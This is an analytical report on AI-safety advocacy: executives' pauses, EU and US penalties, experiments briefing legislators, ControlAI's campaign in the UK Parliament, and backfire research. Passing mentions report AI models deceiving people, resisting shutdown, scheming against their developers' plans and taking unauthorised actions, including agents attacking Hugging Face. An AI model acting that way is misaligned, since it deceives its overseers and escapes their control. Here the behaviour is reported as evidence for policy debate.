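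### What remained by December

The executives' support for limits lasted through the autumn and became more detailed. In September, Altman said that no amount of competitive pressure could justify recklessness, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Later that month, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman published an essay that proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that they would rather never build it than build it in a way that gives up human control.

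The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost" and wanted shared standards so that cautious companies would not fall behind. The company proposed setting thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its progress on this measure.

Their practice changed less than these statements might suggest. In November, ANI's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to release advanced models after the calls to slow down. This is consistent with Altman's promise, since he had said that pacing did not mean stopping. But a listener cannot tell from the word "pacing" how much a company will slow down.

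Anthropic has now volunteered to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making later models more capable. The law that Amodei proposes would require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. He may be reluctant to wait three months while rivals don't wait at all, as in the earlier example of the two companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presents the company's voluntary measures as experiments and does not make them permanent.

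In thezvi's judgment, the companies also delivered less than they had promised on evaluators. Both let outsiders in, but neither gave them the full access an employee has, partly to protect trade secrets. The promise, made in a day, may have been sincere even if no one had considered how hard it would be to keep.

These months are too few to show that the executives' new position will last. Accidents and warnings also kept occurring, so the period cannot show how quickly the effect of a single message fades. A better test would be a year without accidents or warnings in which a rival takes the lead.

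### Fines and audits

No existing law obviously caused any of the six steps. OpenAI gave two reasons for its August pause and Amodei gave two for changing his mind, and none of them was a fine or an audit. Executives might not say publicly that a penalty had influenced them, but there is no sign in these cases that legal penalties changed what they believed.

Penalties can still change what executives do. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company that provides general-purpose AI models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion. The maximum fine for a company with that turnover would be $1.95 billion. If the company believed that skipping a safety measure carried a 10% chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine would be $195 million. An executive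 who considered only the fine would pay for the measure only if it cost less than that, whatever she thought about the risk of extinction.

The audit duties in Illinois differ because an auditor can find a failure before anyone is hurt. Audits make a false promise riskier, but they check only what a company does and records, so they would not detect an executive who privately considered the exercise pointless.

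California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework. According to thezvi, Anthropic wrote one framework for this law and kept a separate policy "for real". If he is right, this is a more direct hint that a company can comply with a law without changing its thinking much. A less cynical explanation is that a company can face penalties for breaking the framework it files, so its lawyers have reason to include only what it is certain to do. In that case the penalty may discourage ambitious promises, a mild version of the backfire that Baum described.

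Amodei's own proposals suggest that executives' beliefs can influence the law. He wants compulsory risk assessments and audits, and an agency with the power to stop a company from training or releasing a dangerous model. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. He was already worried when he asked for these penalties, so researchers who later found worried executives in a regulated industry could easily conclude that the law had caused beliefs that came before it. To avoid this mistake, they would have to survey executives before a law takes effect, and compare companies just above its size threshold with similar companies just below it.

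## Emails to American state legislators about AI policy

American states have written some of the rules that now bind AI companies, such as California's SB 53 and the audit duties in Illinois. Advocates who want more such laws first have to get legislators' attention. In late 2021 two political scientists tested ways to do this by email, and found that stories and facts both made legislative offices about a third more likely to look further into AI policy. The emails did not concern catastrophic risk, and opening a link doesn't show that someone changed their mind. Other experiments measured what officials thought or did about subjects such as rent control and help for veterans. In most of them, officials moved modestly towards the evidence.

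### Six versions of one email

Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who direct a research laboratory on AI governance at Purdue University, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff, 2023). The emails went to nearly every state legislator in the country, so the sample was not limited to those who volunteered. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which made it harder to choose the most favorable analysis afterwards.

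Each email gave some information and an invitation to a webinar for state legislators in December 2021. Offices received one of three kinds of content at random:

| Content | What the email offered |
|---|---|
| Story | An account of, for example, growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error |
| Expert information | Neutral facts about AI, with a fact sheet |
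| Background (control) | A description of the think tank, with a link to its website |

Each email also used one of two frames, chosen at random. One put economic and geopolitical competition first, and the other put ethics and social effects first. Combining the two frames with the three kinds of content made six versions.

Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked through to the further material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. The ethical frame did as well as the economic one in both parties.

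### How much is a 34% increase?

Both percentages are relative to the control group's rate, which the abstract leaves out. The same 34% could describe a handful of extra offices or a large number, as these invented control rates show:

| Control offices that engage | With expert information | With a story | Extra offices per 1,000 story emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.6% | 2.7% | 7 |
| 10% | 12.8% | 13.4% | 34 |
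| 30% | 38.4% | 40.2% | 102 |

An advocate might be happy even with the top row, since an email costs almost nothing to send. The difference between 28% and 34% is no reason to prefer stories, though. If the control rate was 10% and each kind of content went to a third of the offices, the gap between stories and expert information would be 0.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±1.9 points.

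Part of the increase may also come from a difference in the linked material. A fact sheet about AI is useful to a legislator who has to vote on an AI bill, while the think tank's website mostly describes the sender. The experiment therefore supports the modest advice to include material that legislators can use.

Offices in more professional legislatures engaged more with the emails. Some state legislatures meet for only a month a year, while others have many full-time staff. The clicks may well have come from aides rather than legislators. An aide's interest can still matter if she briefs the legislator, but the experiment can't show how often that happened. Schiff and Schiff saw a dilemma, because the legislatures that most need outside information were the least likely to engage with it.

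Offices were also more likely to engage in states that had not yet legislated on AI. This resembles the Harvard lecture, where people new to the arguments changed their views most. But Schiff and Schiff could not randomly assign states' legislative histories, so other differences between the states may explain the result. Legislators in states with AI laws may have had advisers to ask, or may have considered the subject closed for the year. The finding of no party difference may also be out of date, given the partisan division over AI bills examined in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2025).

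### A story can win attention and lose support

Other researchers have found that lawmakers notice personal stories in emails. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomised trials in which researchers sent federal and state lawmakers thousands of emails about substance use, with or without a personal story. These lawmakers already championed the subject, so they were an easier audience than the average legislator.

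Attention did not lead to support in an experiment on childcare. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When "Tried and True" Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, gave state legislators messages in favour of public investment in childcare and found that stories could reduce their support for it. An advocate who judges her emails only by clicks could therefore choose the version that reduces support for her policy.

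The AI experiment has a similar limitation because it measured legislators' attention, not their opinions. A legislator who clicked on a story about competition with China would have counted as engaged even if she concluded that her state should regulate AI companies less so that they could move faster. Schiff and Schiff offered their advice on storytelling both to people who want to speed AI up and to people who want to slow it down.

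### One sentence from the experts

Nathan Lee measured opinions directly in *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?* (2021), a survey of 690 local and state policymakers, including some legislative staff, about needle exchanges, genetically modified food and rent control. For each subject, a randomly chosen group read one sentence stating a conclusion reached by experts at several universities. The conclusions were that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat, and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

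On a 100-point scale, the sentence moved the officials' policy preferences towards the evidence by 8 points on genetically modified food and 9 on rent control. The 4-point shift on needle exchanges was not statistically significant. These are respectable effects for one sentence, especially since most of the officials already knew something about the subjects.

Lee also asked officials what share of experts agreed with each conclusion, and their estimates rose by 8 to 14 points. This is weaker evidence of persuasion, because an official who has just read that experts reached a conclusion can raise her estimate without believing the conclusion herself.

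The three subjects let Lee test whether officials accept only the evidence that suits their party. The finding on needle exchanges was more welcome to Democrats, and the other two were more welcome to Republicans. The table gives the share of officials who took the side the evidence favoured, calculated from Lee's estimates:

| Subject | Democrats, no evidence | Democrats, evidence | Republicans, no evidence | Republicans, evidence |
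|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports needle exchanges | 82% | 86% | 47% | 45% |
| Opposes a ban on genetically modified food | 34% | 44% | 44% | 55% |
| Opposes rent control | 13% | 18% | 49% | 70% |

On genetically modified food, the parties moved by almost the same amount. On rent control, Republicans moved 21 points and Democrats 5. That difference was statistically significant, but not when Lee used the full seven-point scale, which also records small shifts, such as those between strong and moderate support. Lee found that officials in both parties responded to the evidence, but accepted that the results could not rule out partisan motives, partly because people who already strongly agreed had no room to move further.

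Lee then showed the sentence to the officials who had not seen it and asked them again. Those who had disagreed most with the experts moved towards them at least about as much as the undecided did. This is evidence against a backfire effect, though people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, and this part of the study had no control group. *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, by Hicks, Bondi and colleagues, found Lee's published results almost perfectly replicable. An error in the analysis is therefore unlikely, but a test with new officials would be better evidence of whether the effect is general.

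### Strong evidence and weak evidence

Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes a more recent experiment with 232 elected local officials, including mayors and school board members. The researchers gave each official evidence about two of four policies, either strong (several studies with large samples) or weak (one small study or an anecdote). Support rose after strong evidence by about one point on a seven-point scale, or about 17% of the scale's length, which is roughly twice Lee's largest effect. Support barely moved after weak evidence.

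The comparison with weak evidence also makes a demand effect less likely, because officials who only wanted to be helpful should have responded to the anecdotes too.

Warnings about extinction are hard to support with strong evidence, because nobody can run a large study of how often superintelligent systems escape control. By the standard of this experiment, a thought experiment or one alarming incident would probably count as weak evidence. Narrower claims can meet a higher standard. For example, an advocate could show an official repeated tests in which AI models took unauthorised actions, and cite them when asking her to support outside testing.

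### Fifteen minutes with a legislator

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer measured what legislators did in public. He ran his experiments while interning for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators in a state he does not name. In the first, he prepared one-page reports on 16 bills about veterans. For each of 76 legislators, he picked four of the bills at random and discussed them in a short meeting. He described what each bill would change and what it would cost, and said that the caucus had not endorsed any of them.

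Legislators cosponsored (publicly added their names to) 13.5% of the bills Zelizer had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he had not, a difference of 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 9.6). He told the Niskanen Center that the meetings took about 15 minutes, and that talking to 20 legislators about a bill gained roughly one extra cosponsor.

That average includes one bill with a serious drafting error, which Zelizer's briefing criticised. Among legislators who had not heard the criticism, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among those who had, cosponsorship was 16 points lower and votes for the bill were 17 points lower. Only about 20 legislators had the critical briefing, so these figures are uncertain. But if briefings worked only by reminding legislators that a bill existed, or by making them want to please a friendly intern, this one should have raised support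 too. Zelizer's figures imply that briefings on the other fifteen bills raised cosponsorship from about 4% to about 10%, a much larger proportional increase than the average suggests.

The legislators also did not know that Zelizer would check the public record of what they signed, so the result is harder to attribute to a demand effect than a survey answer would be.

The briefings worked best on legislators whose politics already inclined them towards a bill, and did not convince those unlikely to support it. Zelizer calls this polarisation because the two groups ended up further apart. The term doesn't mean that the unlikely supporters became more hostile. There was a similar pattern in the British petition experiments.

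### What colleagues pass on

Most legislators in Zelizer's study shared an office suite with a colleague, so he could test whether a briefing also influenced officemates who hadn't attended. He repeated the experiment the next year and combined the results. In his dissertation, the effect on an officemate is nearly 80% as large as the effect on the legislator he briefed. In the later interview, he put it at about 60%, or three cosponsorships through officemates for every five through direct briefings. Either figure suggests that advocates who count only the people they met will underestimate their influence.

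In another experiment, newly elected legislators from both parties discussed randomly selected bills at meetings of their caucus. Discussion increased support for the bills, and cosponsorship rose most among legislators from the party opposite the sponsor's. Without discussion, legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's political views were close to their own, but discussion almost eliminated this reluctance. Because the experiment randomized bills, it had fewer independent comparisons than the number of legislators suggests. Still, it gives advocates some reason to get an AI bill onto a cross-party group's agenda early, before legislators know it mainly by its sponsor's party.

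Veterans' bills are an easy case, however. Most people like the idea of helping veterans, and the bills that failed usually failed over money. Of the 579 lobbyists registered in the state, none represented a veterans' group. A legislator considering limits on AI companies will hear from lobbyists paid to oppose those limits. Zelizer also worked for a group inside the legislature, and all 76 legislators he approached agreed to meet him. A campaigner from outside will get fewer meetings, and legislators may trust her less.

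### Following officials for longer

Lee measured opinions within a single survey, and Good Authority reports no follow-up. Legislators may remain cosponsors of a bill after forgetting the briefing, so Zelizer's results could include lasting actions by people whose beliefs did not last. No known experiment has given officials or civil servants a message about AI and measured their views again months later, even in 2025 and 2026, when more of them had AI bills to consider.

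Researchers could still compare what the offices in the 2021 email experiment did afterwards, because each office received a randomly chosen email. They would probably detect no difference, even if the emails had some effect. If stories led an extra 3.4% of offices to engage, and one in ten of those offices cosponsored an AI bill as a result, cosponsorship would rise by 0.34 percentage points. If 10% of offices would have cosponsored such a bill anyway, detecting that rise would take more than 100,000 offices in each group.

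Personal briefings are more promising than emails. A researcher could brief each legislator on a random four of sixteen AI bills, as Zelizer did with veterans' bills. In the next session, the researcher would compare each legislator's support for bills similar to those four with their support for bills similar to the other twelve. Comparing bills within each legislator would get more data from a small group. The bills would need to cover separate subjects, because a legislator who learns why one AI bill requires outside tests may apply the same reasoning to another.

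## Briefings on extinction risk for British parliamentarians

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, reports that about half of the British parliamentarians it briefs on human extinction go on to sign its public statement. By comparison, Adam Zelizer talked to about twenty state legislators for each extra cosponsor he gained on a bill about veterans. This comparison is biased in ControlAI's favour, because Zelizer could measure his result against bills he had not discussed, while ControlAI has no control group. ControlAI's campaign does show that the word "extinction" doesn't stop politicians from signing, and some signatories later took more demanding steps.

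### What parliamentarians heard and signed

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. It asked all lawmakers for meetings without an introduction, according to Andrea (2026), who works there. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, Leticia García Martínez, an economist who leads the work in Britain, counts 140 first briefings between September 2024 and February 2026. She met the parliamentarian, and not just their staff, in all but 14. About 42% of the briefings were with members of the House of Commons (MPs), 35% with members of the House of Lords (peers) and 22% with members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

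García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. After hearing about extinction risk, usually for about 45 minutes, the parliamentarians were asked to put their names to a statement of three short paragraphs.

The signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have publicly said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They praise specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services, but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They call on the UK to secure the benefits and reduce the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

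By 5 May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed the statement, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-writer. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. When García Martínez first showed the statement to MPs and staff, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Messages about extinction did worst when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans to choose between themes, but the parliamentarians didn't have to choose between extinction and jobs.

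The wording also makes the statement easier to sign than it may first appear. Signatories only have to accept that eminent people have warned of a risk of extinction, although lgonza describes them as recognising the risk itself. They do make the warning about security themselves, and the governing Labour Party had already promised the regulation. A Labour MP might sign because she wants her party to keep its word, and a Conservative because he worries about national security. To learn whether the word "extinction" gains or loses signatures, ControlAI would have to show a randomly chosen half of parliamentarians a version without it.

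### What the adviser learned

García Martínez's lessons draw on all four kinds of appeal, though some of the lessons are about how to deliver a message rather than what to include in it.

| Lesson | What she does | Kind of appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Use expert authority | Shows who signed the 2023 statement on extinction before making a claim of her own | Rational-argument |
| Give examples of unprogrammed behaviour | Describes AI models that deceived people or resisted shutdown, although no engineer had programmed them to | Rational-argument |
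| Offer an action | Explains early on what a lawmaker can do | Ego-involving, and partly ego-defensive |
| Show that the public cares | Brings polls and newspaper articles | Reward-punishment |
| Give every party the same message | Makes the same case to Conservatives and Labour | None by itself |
| Keep in touch | Writes again, asks for introductions, stays for coffee | None by itself |

If García Martínez begins by listing people who have said that AI could cause extinction, the listener wants to know what worries them, whereas if she makes the claim herself, she is asked how it could happen and has to prove it. Beginning with the list relies on the credibility of the people on it, and Kelman found that a speaker's credibility could change opinions even when listeners were not thinking about the speaker. Some parliamentarians object that executives exaggerate AI's power to attract investors.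 She replies that Hinton left Google to speak freely, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same.

A list of worried experts doesn't show how many others disagree. A parliamentarian who signs a statement because of Hinton and Bengio may feel misled when a lobbyist points out that LeCun disagrees. If the advocate mentions LeCun's disagreement first, the briefing is less persuasive initially, but more of its effect may last.

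García Martínez uses the examples of unprogrammed behaviour to answer people who can't imagine today's AI as dangerous. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. To explain how developers train AI, she says it is "grown, not built". Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that nobody programs AI systems to deceive. Some assume that a system must be conscious or evil to scheme, so she explains that it only has to work out that its developers' plan is not the best way to reach its goal.

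García Martínez learned the lesson about action from a parliamentarian who interrupted her to say that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. Telling parliamentarians what they can do appeals to their role as lawmakers. It may also make the problem less overwhelming and so give them less reason to avoid it, as Witte's theory of fear appeals would predict. García Martínez also found that parliamentarians valued a setting where they could ask "silly questions", which similarly protects their self-image.

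She had expected the parties to differ more than they did. A background in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who worked in technology seemed to matter more than party. She gives everyone the same message, which avoids embarrassment if colleagues compare notes, but chooses examples to suit the listener. Using one message is broadly in line with Argyle and colleagues' finding that tailored messages persuaded no better than a generic one.

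Repeated contact mainly helps to get parliamentarians' attention. They receive so much correspondence that a third email may be the first one they notice, and García Martínez says that nobody has been angry with her for following up. She also advises accepting a coffee even when time is short. This builds a relationship, which could lead to what Kelman called identification.

García Martínez bases her conclusions on her own meetings with parliamentarians. She used most of these methods together, so we can't tell which one gained the signatures. She recommends keeping about 80% of a pitch constant and experimenting with the rest. She could have tested some of her lessons with very little extra work by choosing at random which parliamentarians heard each variation.

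### How half can sign without anyone being persuaded

lgonza reports that about 48.5% of politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after a meeting. The figure leaves out anyone who signed by email or before the meeting started. It is sensible to exclude them, but it doesn't solve the problem of selection, because a politician who has not yet signed may still be ready to.

The signatories are also a small share of those who could have signed. lgonza puts them at about 8.9% of all parliamentarians, but the true share is closer to 7%. The 8.9% figure implies a total of 1,404 seats, while the Commons has 650, the Lords has more than 700 members, and the three devolved legislatures had 279 seats at the time, which adds up to more than 1,600. lgonza's figure probably includes the devolved signatories but not the seats in their legislatures.

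The gap between 48.5% and 7% exists partly because ControlAI has not met most parliamentarians. Those it did meet had agreed to give up their time for the subject. Suppose, with invented figures, that 160 of 1,700 parliamentarians would sign any moderate statement in favour of AI regulation, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to accept a meeting:

| | Ready to sign | Not ready to sign | Total |
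|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentarians invited | 160 | 1,540 | 1,700 |
| Accept a meeting | 80 (50%) | 77 (5%) | 157 |
| Sign afterwards | 80 | 0 | 80 |

In this example, 51% of those who attend a meeting sign without anyone changing their mind. ControlAI would still have achieved something, because the 80 might never have signed if nobody had asked them.

The briefings probably persuaded more of the people who heard them than in this example, but fewer than half. Many of the parliamentarians had never heard of the risk from superintelligence, so they can't have held a settled view of it, but they could already have been inclined to regulate technology companies.

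The briefings also don't account for all 125 signatures. ControlAI had held just over 160 meetings by May 2026. If each was with a different politician who did not yet support the campaign, a rate of 48.5% would give about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 unexplained. Constituents sent more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza credits these with only five to ten signatures. Many of the rest may have come through colleagues. García Martínez says that once 40 to 50 parliamentarians had signed, they began to introduce others, and that MPs found it easier to join when people they trusted had done so.

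In May 2025 she put her success rate at one in three of the lawmakers she met. The rate later rose to about one in two, possibly because her pitch improved, because existing signatories made it safer for others to join, or because they introduced her to colleagues who were likely to agree. Some lawmakers she met early on may also have signed months later.

García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but the published signature totals don't clearly support this. One in three of the first 70 or so lawmakers signed, which makes about 25 signatures by mid-May 2025. The total then grew by about 11 a month, passing 100 around December, and by about 5 a month after that, reaching 125 in early May 2026. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as more than 125.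 The slowdown may only mean that ControlAI's staff were spending more of their time on legislation by then.

ControlAI could measure the effect of its invitations by sending them in random order. If it invited 850 parliamentarians this year and 850 next year, it could compare how many in each half had signed before it invited the second half. The comparison would include those who declined to meet. A difference between 5% and 1% would be easy to detect with groups this large. An anonymous survey of both halves would then show whether their opinions also differed.

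### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-writer compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns and concluded that its recruitment was among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They declare an obvious potential conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some of ControlAI's staff founded, and ControlAI had the chance to comment on their draft. They also conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

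Four of the eight campaigns had figures for MPs that allow a reasonably direct comparison of speed:

| Campaign | Period | All signatories per year | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, for AI regulation | 16 months | 94 | About 35 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | About 5.5 years | 45 | 35 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | About 12 months | 87 | 87 |
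| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 3.5 years | 118 | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 3 years | 17 | 17 |

ControlAI's recruitment rate depends heavily on peers and devolved legislators. Among MPs alone, it recruited no faster than Zero Hour and more slowly than two of the others. Peers do not face voters, so signing may be less politically risky for them.

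Comparing ControlAI with the People's Pledge and the Big Ask can be fairly defended. The People's Pledge started when 61% of the public already wanted a referendum, while hardly any politicians had heard of extinction risk from AI when ControlAI began. ControlAI also had only about three people working on British parliamentarians. The Big Ask, led by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, collected signatures on a parliamentary motion, which is an easy way for an MP to show support. Its supporters had also written to MPs in very large numbers.

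But lgonza and the co-writer rated for themselves how new each issue was and how much each campaign asked for. They rate ControlAI's request as highly demanding, the same as Zero Hour's request to back a particular bill, though ControlAI's general call for the government to keep its promise seems less demanding. The Big Ask also ended with the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI has yet to win a law.

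### How a public signature can hold a view in place

García Martínez calls a signature a tangible and verifiable sign that a politician understands and cares about the issue. It is better evidence than praise for a briefing, since parliamentarians are usually too polite to say that a meeting was not useful. But a signature shows only what someone supported on one day. In Katz's terms, signing is an action, and the attitude behind it could be strong, weak or about something else.

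Signing in public may nevertheless help a view last, partly because a politician who removes her name has to explain why to colleagues, campaigners and perhaps journalists. This does more to preserve her public position than her belief, since it can keep her on the list even if she no longer worries about AI.

A parliamentarian who signs also has to defend her choice. García Martínez points out that signatories need to tell constituents in their own words why they signed, and can't just say that some nice people made a good pitch. To explain herself, she has to look for reasons she can stand behind, and she may connect them with values she already holds. Even if she signed as a favour to a friendly adviser, this could lead her to internalise the opinion, in Kelman's terms. His experiment with seventh-grade students also suggests that support changes minds more when people give it freely.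 This is an advantage for ControlAI, which had no contracts or jobs to offer.

Finally, a signature can give a politician a new role. Colleagues start to ask her about AI, and campaigners offer help with speeches. If she then dropped the subject, she would lose part of her public identity, though a much smaller part than Hinton or Bengio would lose.

The same pressures can keep opponents from changing their position. A minister who has told Parliament that a ban is the wrong approach will find it harder to support one later, but a backbencher who says no in a private meeting can sign next year without embarrassment. An advocate therefore has good reason to ask for public support but let people refuse in private.

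ControlAI's published totals can't show whether anyone withdrew or lost interest, because new names could replace old ones. To find out, researchers would have to compare lists of signatories from several dates, search the parliamentary record for each person, and allow for those who lost their seats. Scotland and Wales held elections two days after lgonza's count, and the Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election.

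### From speeches to a bill

On 8 January 2026, the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax opened a Lords debate on whether advanced AI would remain safe and controllable. In the record published by Parallel Parliament (2026), he thanks ControlAI for help with his speech and asks the government to recognise the threat of extinction, prevent superintelligence in Britain and champion an international ban. He also says he first spoke in the Lords on the subject in his twenties, so ControlAI evidently didn't introduce him to it, though it may have helped him act on an old concern.

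Other speakers used ControlAI's arguments. Baroness Foster said that AI systems are grown rather than built piece by piece, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how they work. Eight months earlier, García Martínez had recommended both points as memorable. The speeches show that politicians will repeat such arguments in public, but the speakers may not have remembered them for eight months. Baroness Ritchie thanked ControlAI's advisers for their briefings, so the speakers may have heard the points again just before the debate.

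Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. In the debate, which Westminster Brief reproduces, nine other peers spoke before the minister replied. Nearly all accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous, but five of the nine doubted or opposed a moratorium. One thought it desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it, and preferred an ethics commission and a consultation on compulsory safety tests.

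Another peer accepted that well-informed people put the risk at around 10%, but worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West held back. ControlAI did not want people to draw that conclusion, so a briefing that led him to it would have backfired, but nothing in the debate shows that one did. He still wanted almost unlimited resources for checking whether AI systems pursue the aims people intend.

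On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel and 11 others from three parties took the larger step of proposing an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened large-scale harm. At least three of the 12 had signed ControlAI's statement, but even if all 12 had, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs on its list. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May.

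On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would ban developing AI able to override or evade the authorities in ways that seriously damage national security. Offenders could face large fines or prison, and the government would have to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's support.

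A week later, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. If all of them had signed the original statement, around three-quarters of its 93 Westminster signatories would have moved from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. But some may be new supporters, so the real share could be much lower. Comparing the two lists would show how many signatories moved.

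These steps suggest that at least some signatories meant what they signed. But they followed both further contact with ControlAI and new events. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July, two months before the bill, and Sobel called the attack "an early warning shot" and urged action while there was still time. A politician who supported a ban in September may have been responding to the attack, to a briefing a year earlier, or to both.

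### What ministers and critics said

Doubts in Parliament about ControlAI's case go beyond enforcement. In the 8 January debate, the Green peer Baroness Bennett said there was a great deal of hype about human-level AI, and that growing numbers of experts think language models will never reach it without some physical form. She preferred to talk about power cuts and damaged undersea cables. Her doubt about language models resembles LeCun's view, and answering it would take evidence about what AI can do rather than a longer list of worried experts.

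Ministers took the possibility of superintelligence seriously from the start but would not promise a law. In a written answer of 3 December 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged considerable uncertainty and new risks. In January, Lord Leong told peers that the government wanted to regulate most AI where people use it, through existing regulators. He personally doubted that one bill could cover everything. When Lord Clement-Jones asked whether this gave the developers of general AI "a free pass", Lord Leong said the government was still working out where to regulate.

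ControlAI mostly reached people who don't decide AI policy. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between ministers and AI companies or their supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. A minister who heard ControlAI's case would therefore also have heard others, unlike the participants in most persuasion experiments. The count doesn't prove that the industry decided the policy, because ministers have many ordinary reasons to meet companies.

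By September the government had moved a little. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported that it rejected the ban but was exploring narrower action on national security risks. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that the shift to framing regulation as a security issue matters more than the fate of the bill, because security concerns lead governments to accept economic costs they would otherwise refuse. Sobel had also appealed to national security when he told MPs that superintelligence would be like a rogue power inside British data centres.

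Burnham went further in late November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI could soon advance faster than people's ability to control it, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He promised to make control of AI the main aim of Britain's year as chair of the G20 group of large economies, and he hopes the group's leaders will sign a "Manchester compact" in November 2027.

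ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Burnham was still new as prime minister in July. He based his warning on the judgment of the government's AI Security Institute, and said that AI systems able to build better ones without human help had come much closer in recent months. The institute, the summer's accidents, the change of prime minister and the 125 signatures could all have contributed to the warning, and the public record doesn't show how much each one did.

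## Whether warnings about AI have backfired in the United States

Two months before Andy Burnham told MPs that AI might outrun human control, Donald Trump promised never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. Some people who want AI regulated think that years of warnings about catastrophe helped produce this resistance, or even helped start the race between AI companies. There is more evidence for the claim about the race. On average, messages rarely push people towards the opposite view, but OpenAI's founders treated the danger of AI as a reason to build it before Google did. American politicians are divided by party over AI, but that division was already visible in state debates about racial bias and the size of government rather than extinction.

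### How often corrections backfire

Most beliefs about backfire go back to five experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with university students in 2005 and 2006. Students read a mock news article in which a politician made a misleading claim, and some, chosen at random, also read a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it.

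The best-known result concerned weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Among conservatives who read no correction, 32% believed that Iraq had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 64% of those who read one. But the experiment included only 33 conservatives, so the percentages correspond to 6 out of 19 and 9 out of 14. The 32-point difference has a margin of error of about 33 points either way. When Nyhan and Reifler tried a simpler version the next year, the correction made conservatives less likely to hold the false belief. According to *Processing political misinformation*, they suggested that conservatives had come to care less about the war. That paper also describes two experiments on Trump's supporters and opponents, neither of which found such a backfire.

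In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) complains that journalists treated his backfire result as a general law. He now considers backfire "extremely rare in practice", and larger experiments support him. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2019), more than 10,100 people read corrections on 52 divisive issues, and no correction backfired. In that study, corrections significantly improved conservatives' beliefs on 83% of issues, liberals' on 85% and moderates' on 96% (Mind Hacks, *The backfire effect is elusive*, 2018).

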